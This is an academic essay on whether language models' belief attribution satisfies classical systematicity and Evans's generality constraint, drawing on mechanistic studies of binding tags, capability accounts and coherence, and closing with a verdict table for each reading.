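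A defender of networks can agree that the tags give the representations structure but hold that the vectors' other properties are informative too. Suppose a story has 20 characters, and a model asked about the tenth reports the eleventh's belief. If the tags were ordinary symbols, "10" would be no more like "11" than like "3", and we would have no reason to expect this mistake more than any other. Purely random hardware faults wouldn't explain it either, because they wouldn't favour neighbours. The vectors explain the mistake because the tags for neighbouring positions are close together. The vectors also explain why researchers can mix two tags to make a usable third, which they couldn't do with symbols such as $x$ and $y$. A theory of cognition should explain which belief a system attributes to whom, so here it has to include the vectors.

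Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they were asking why the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others. To explain this, the defender has to say that the model uses the same character tag with different contents and the same content with different tags, which is very close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own explanation. This reply seems right, because the model's reusable parts explain why it can recombine agents and beliefs. Such a network may well implement a rough kind of symbolic system, but it doesn't merely implement one, since the geometry of its vectors explains its mistakes.

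Millière and Buckner are more cautious. They think the evidence suggests that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden compositional structure, but that it remains debatable whether this amounts to implementing a classical architecture. The answer depends partly on what "classical" means. Models qualify when they use lookbacks if a classical system only needs reusable parts and operations that depend on how the parts fit together, but not if its symbols must also be strictly discrete.

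The generality constraint doesn't depend on how this debate turns out, because Evans didn't want to be committed to thinkers using symbols, as Queloz (2025) emphasizes in *Explainability Through Systematicity*. Queloz also questions Fodor's inference from the pattern in what people can think to a language of thought, since a cause needn't have the same structure as its effect. This inference is hard to check in humans, but researchers can check it in a language model by replacing one part of an internal state at a time. The result varies with the task. Models used reusable tags to match people with countries, but on a multiple-choice task tulu-13b wrote the label directly into each option. A network could therefore be fairly classical on one task and not on another.

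### Does it matter that training produced the mechanism?

Fodor and McLaughlin wanted the architecture of a mind to guarantee that it is systematic, so reusable parts alone don't meet their demand. Transformers clearly don't meet it, and Queloz notes that classical systems probably can't either. Li and Webb's experiments showed that the transformer architecture neither guarantees reliable tags nor is necessary for them. Their reliability depended instead on how varied the training data were.

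Even if a language model's architecture doesn't guarantee that it will be systematic, its systematicity may not be a coincidence. Stone doesn't have to be round, but beaches reliably have round pebbles because waves wear down whatever sticks out. Training might make models systematic in a similar way. It adjusts the model after each mistake, and when the pairings are varied enough, it is presumably easier to learn one reusable tag than to learn every pairing separately. If this is right, training explains why models tend to be systematic even though they didn't have to be.

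If systematicity comes from training, we should expect gaps where the training data vary little, perhaps for rare attitudes or deeply nested beliefs. Millière and Buckner report a difference of roughly this kind between *lexical* generalization, which puts familiar words into familiar structures, and *structural* generalization, which requires new structures. In tests with artificial data, standard transformers were nearly perfect at lexical generalization but failed almost completely at structural generalization, such as nesting phrases more deeply than in training. Replacing Anna with Ben is a lexical change, but moving from Ben's belief to Anna's belief about it may be a structural one. Later work traced some of the structural failures to accidental patterns in the data. When researchers removed these patterns without changing what the sentences meant, the networks improved significantly.

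Vegner and colleagues argue that a systematic learner should need training data in proportion to the number of concepts, because it can learn each concept once and reuse it, while a learner that treats every combination separately should need exponentially more. They cite a 2023 study of image generators by Maya Okawa and colleagues, in which the number of training steps needed for a new combination grew exponentially with the number of features that separated it from familiar ones. If language models learn in a similar way, a model could recombine parts freely in situations close to its training data long before it could do so in less familiar ones.

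The origin of the mechanism matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand but not for Evans's. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain a regularity across minds, so they would care whether training produces systematicity every time or only under favourable conditions. Evans's constraint applies to one thinker at a time, however she came to satisfy it. A model that can combine every agent with every belief it can represent therefore satisfies the constraint, even if a slightly different training run would have left gaps.

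### Lapses and gaps

When a model gives a wrong answer about Ben, it may be unable to represent his belief, or it may be able to but have made a mistake. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it is best explained as being directed at that task, which doesn't imply that the model has a will.

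We can check this by changing the input. The output should change when we alter something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we alter something that doesn't. If we tell a model to answer "57" to everything and then ask for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer. But it would also have answered "57" to 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding.

The same check would help with KaBLE. When a question states that Mary believes *p* and then asks whether she does, a model may answer "yes" only because the words repeat. We could change the text so that James believes *p* and Mary believes something else. If the model still says that Mary believes *p*, it wasn't tracking her beliefs. For questions about the user, we could keep "I believe that *p*" and vary whether *p* is true. If the model's answer changes with the truth of *p*, it is probably judging *p* or correcting the user. In that case, its wrong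 answers aren't attempts to report what the user believes, and Harding and Sharadin would set them aside.

This check may excuse too much. Olmo2 13B's answers about Marta depended on what David had seen, which shouldn't have mattered. According to the check, the model wasn't trying to report Marta's belief, so these answers don't count against it. But a model that couldn't keep two people's beliefs apart would make the same kind of mistake. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour can't always settle what a model's output is directed at. They warn against crediting a model with a capability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that researchers may have to examine its internal states. Researchers will probably have to do so often with belief attribution, because confusing two agents is one of the main failures we want to detect.

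The word "reliably" also needs care. Since a high average can hide a gap that violates the strong version of the generality constraint, we have to apply the standard to each pairing separately:

$$\text{for every } (a, p), \text{ there is some } C \text{ in which the model reliably represents } B(a, p),$$

where $C$ is a set of background conditions. This allows a model to need one wording for Anna and another for Ben. It would be more demanding to require a single $C$ that works for every pairing. Evans asks only that a thinker have the conceptual resources for a thought, so he probably needs only the version in which $C$ can vary.

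We also have to decide how much help $C$ can include. Harding and Sharadin count prompts as background conditions, but suggest that sufficiently complex machinery around a model creates a new model. This distinction seems sensible. Qwen2.5-7B's base version attributed nested beliefs correctly when the prompt included step-by-step guidance, which is some evidence that it already had the capability. When a separate program tracks a story for GPT-4o, we should credit the combination, not GPT-4o alone.

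Vegner and colleagues describe a case in which a model had information but couldn't recombine it. In 2024, Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that involved recombining hidden variables. They could decode the variables from the model's activations, but the model didn't use them on tasks unlike those in training. It succeeded only with the help of an additional network that took the decoded variables as input. So when a model gives a wrong answer even though a probe can read the right pairing from its activations, the error may reflect an inability to use the pairing rather than an occasional lapse.

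We should judge people the same way. They scored 82.7% on the passages about what characters think or where they look, but nobody concludes from this that one adult in six can't attribute beliefs. Psychologists have long disputed when children understand that hidden objects still exist, partly because, as Vegner and colleagues note, a distracted or uninterested child may not show what she knows. Adults who lose track of deeply nested beliefs do better when they can watch actors perform the scene. We call such failures lapses because they become rarer when the task gets easier and don't depend on one particular person or belief.

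By this standard, many of the models' known failures look like lapses. Models often do better when there are fewer people to track, or when a text puts each fact in its own sentence. Lake and Baroni's network had trouble with yellow discs, which looks more like a gap, since yellow should be no harder than green. Millière and Buckner think the dispute about that network depends on whether we want to model an idealized symbolic system or actual people, who are sometimes unsystematic. Either aim is reasonable, but we can't excuse people's mistakes as lapses and treat the same mistakes in a model as proof of incompetence. Equally, if a person could attribute any belief to anyone, except the belief about the blue cup to Ben, we would think she had a gap too.

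Harding and Sharadin think it would be fair to say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, this account of capabilities implies that a complete lookup table can attribute every belief to every agent in it, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would find unsatisfying. The account therefore fits the behavioural reading of systematicity best. It can cover the representational reading too, but only if we define success partly in terms of the model's internal states, which Harding and Sharadin allow.

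### Does a system that attributes beliefs have to be coherent?

A model could form every pairing and still contradict itself from one sentence to the next. Queloz distinguishes *microsystematicity*, the structure inside a single thought, from *macrosystematicity*, how well a whole body of thoughts fits together, and thinks Fodor's influence has led people to neglect the second. Ideally, the thoughts would be consistent, support one another, leave no obvious gaps and follow from a small number of general principles. His "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that work toward this ideal. He says the original challenge has lost much of its difficulty, partly because of Lake and Baroni's results, but Goodale and Mascarenhas's re-test suggests that this conclusion is premature.

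The beliefs a model attributes don't have to be consistent with one another. Anna may think the cup is blue while Ben thinks it is red. Cara may even believe both that the key is lost and that it is in her pocket. A model that could only attribute consistent sets of beliefs would be worse at representing people and less able to recombine agents and contents.

The model's own claims about Anna do need some consistency. If one claim is that she thinks the cup is blue and the next is that she doesn't, although nothing has happened in between, it is hard to tell what belief the model attributes to her. Queloz argues that a system must strive for consistency to count as thinking, meaning that it tends to produce consistent outputs and to correct inconsistencies when they arise. He cites Bernard Williams's suggestion that we might call someone's beliefs "propositional moods" if they changed too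 often without any change in the world. Attributing beliefs seems to require some consistency of this kind, but far less than the full ideal. We can know what our neighbours believe without having general principles that explain why they believe it.

Queloz also complains that models contradict themselves across conversations. This matters more for a public figure whose views the model learned about in training than for a fictional character. If two users write unrelated stories about someone called Anna, the model shouldn't carry her beliefs from one story to the other.

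Queloz adapts an example from Andy Clark about a robot that is supposed to think, but can only say "The cat is on the mat" when it sees a cat on a mat. We would doubt that it thinks even that, because it shows no sign of being able to think that the mat is on the cat. This supports the demand for recombination, but Robert Brandom and other holists would ask for more. They hold that having a concept also requires knowing some of what follows from applying it. On their view, a model that says Ben thinks the key is lost, but never expects him to look for it, may not understand what believing is. The generality constraint alone doesn't require this, because it concerns which attributions a thinker can form, not what she infers from them. Even the holists' requirement could be met without all the attributions forming a single coherent system.

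### The verdict under each reading

These verdicts take for granted that a model's internal states can count as attributing beliefs. They concern only whether the parts recombine.

| Reading | What a model must be able to do | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural systematicity | answer correctly when Anna and Ben swap beliefs | probably met in short, simple stories | models do well with many combinations of names and contents, but nobody seems to have published scores for held-out pairings |
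| Representational systematicity | produce those answers using reusable parts for agents and contents | partly met, in a few open models | changing a character's tag alone changes the answer, but the experiments don't swap believer and topic |
| Strong Evans | combine every agent with every belief it can represent | open | tags could in principle join any pair, but averages could hide gaps, and the known failures have other possible explanations |
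| Weak Evans | combine agents and beliefs across some reasonable range | met for simple beliefs about objects | the same mechanism handles many characters, containers and contents |
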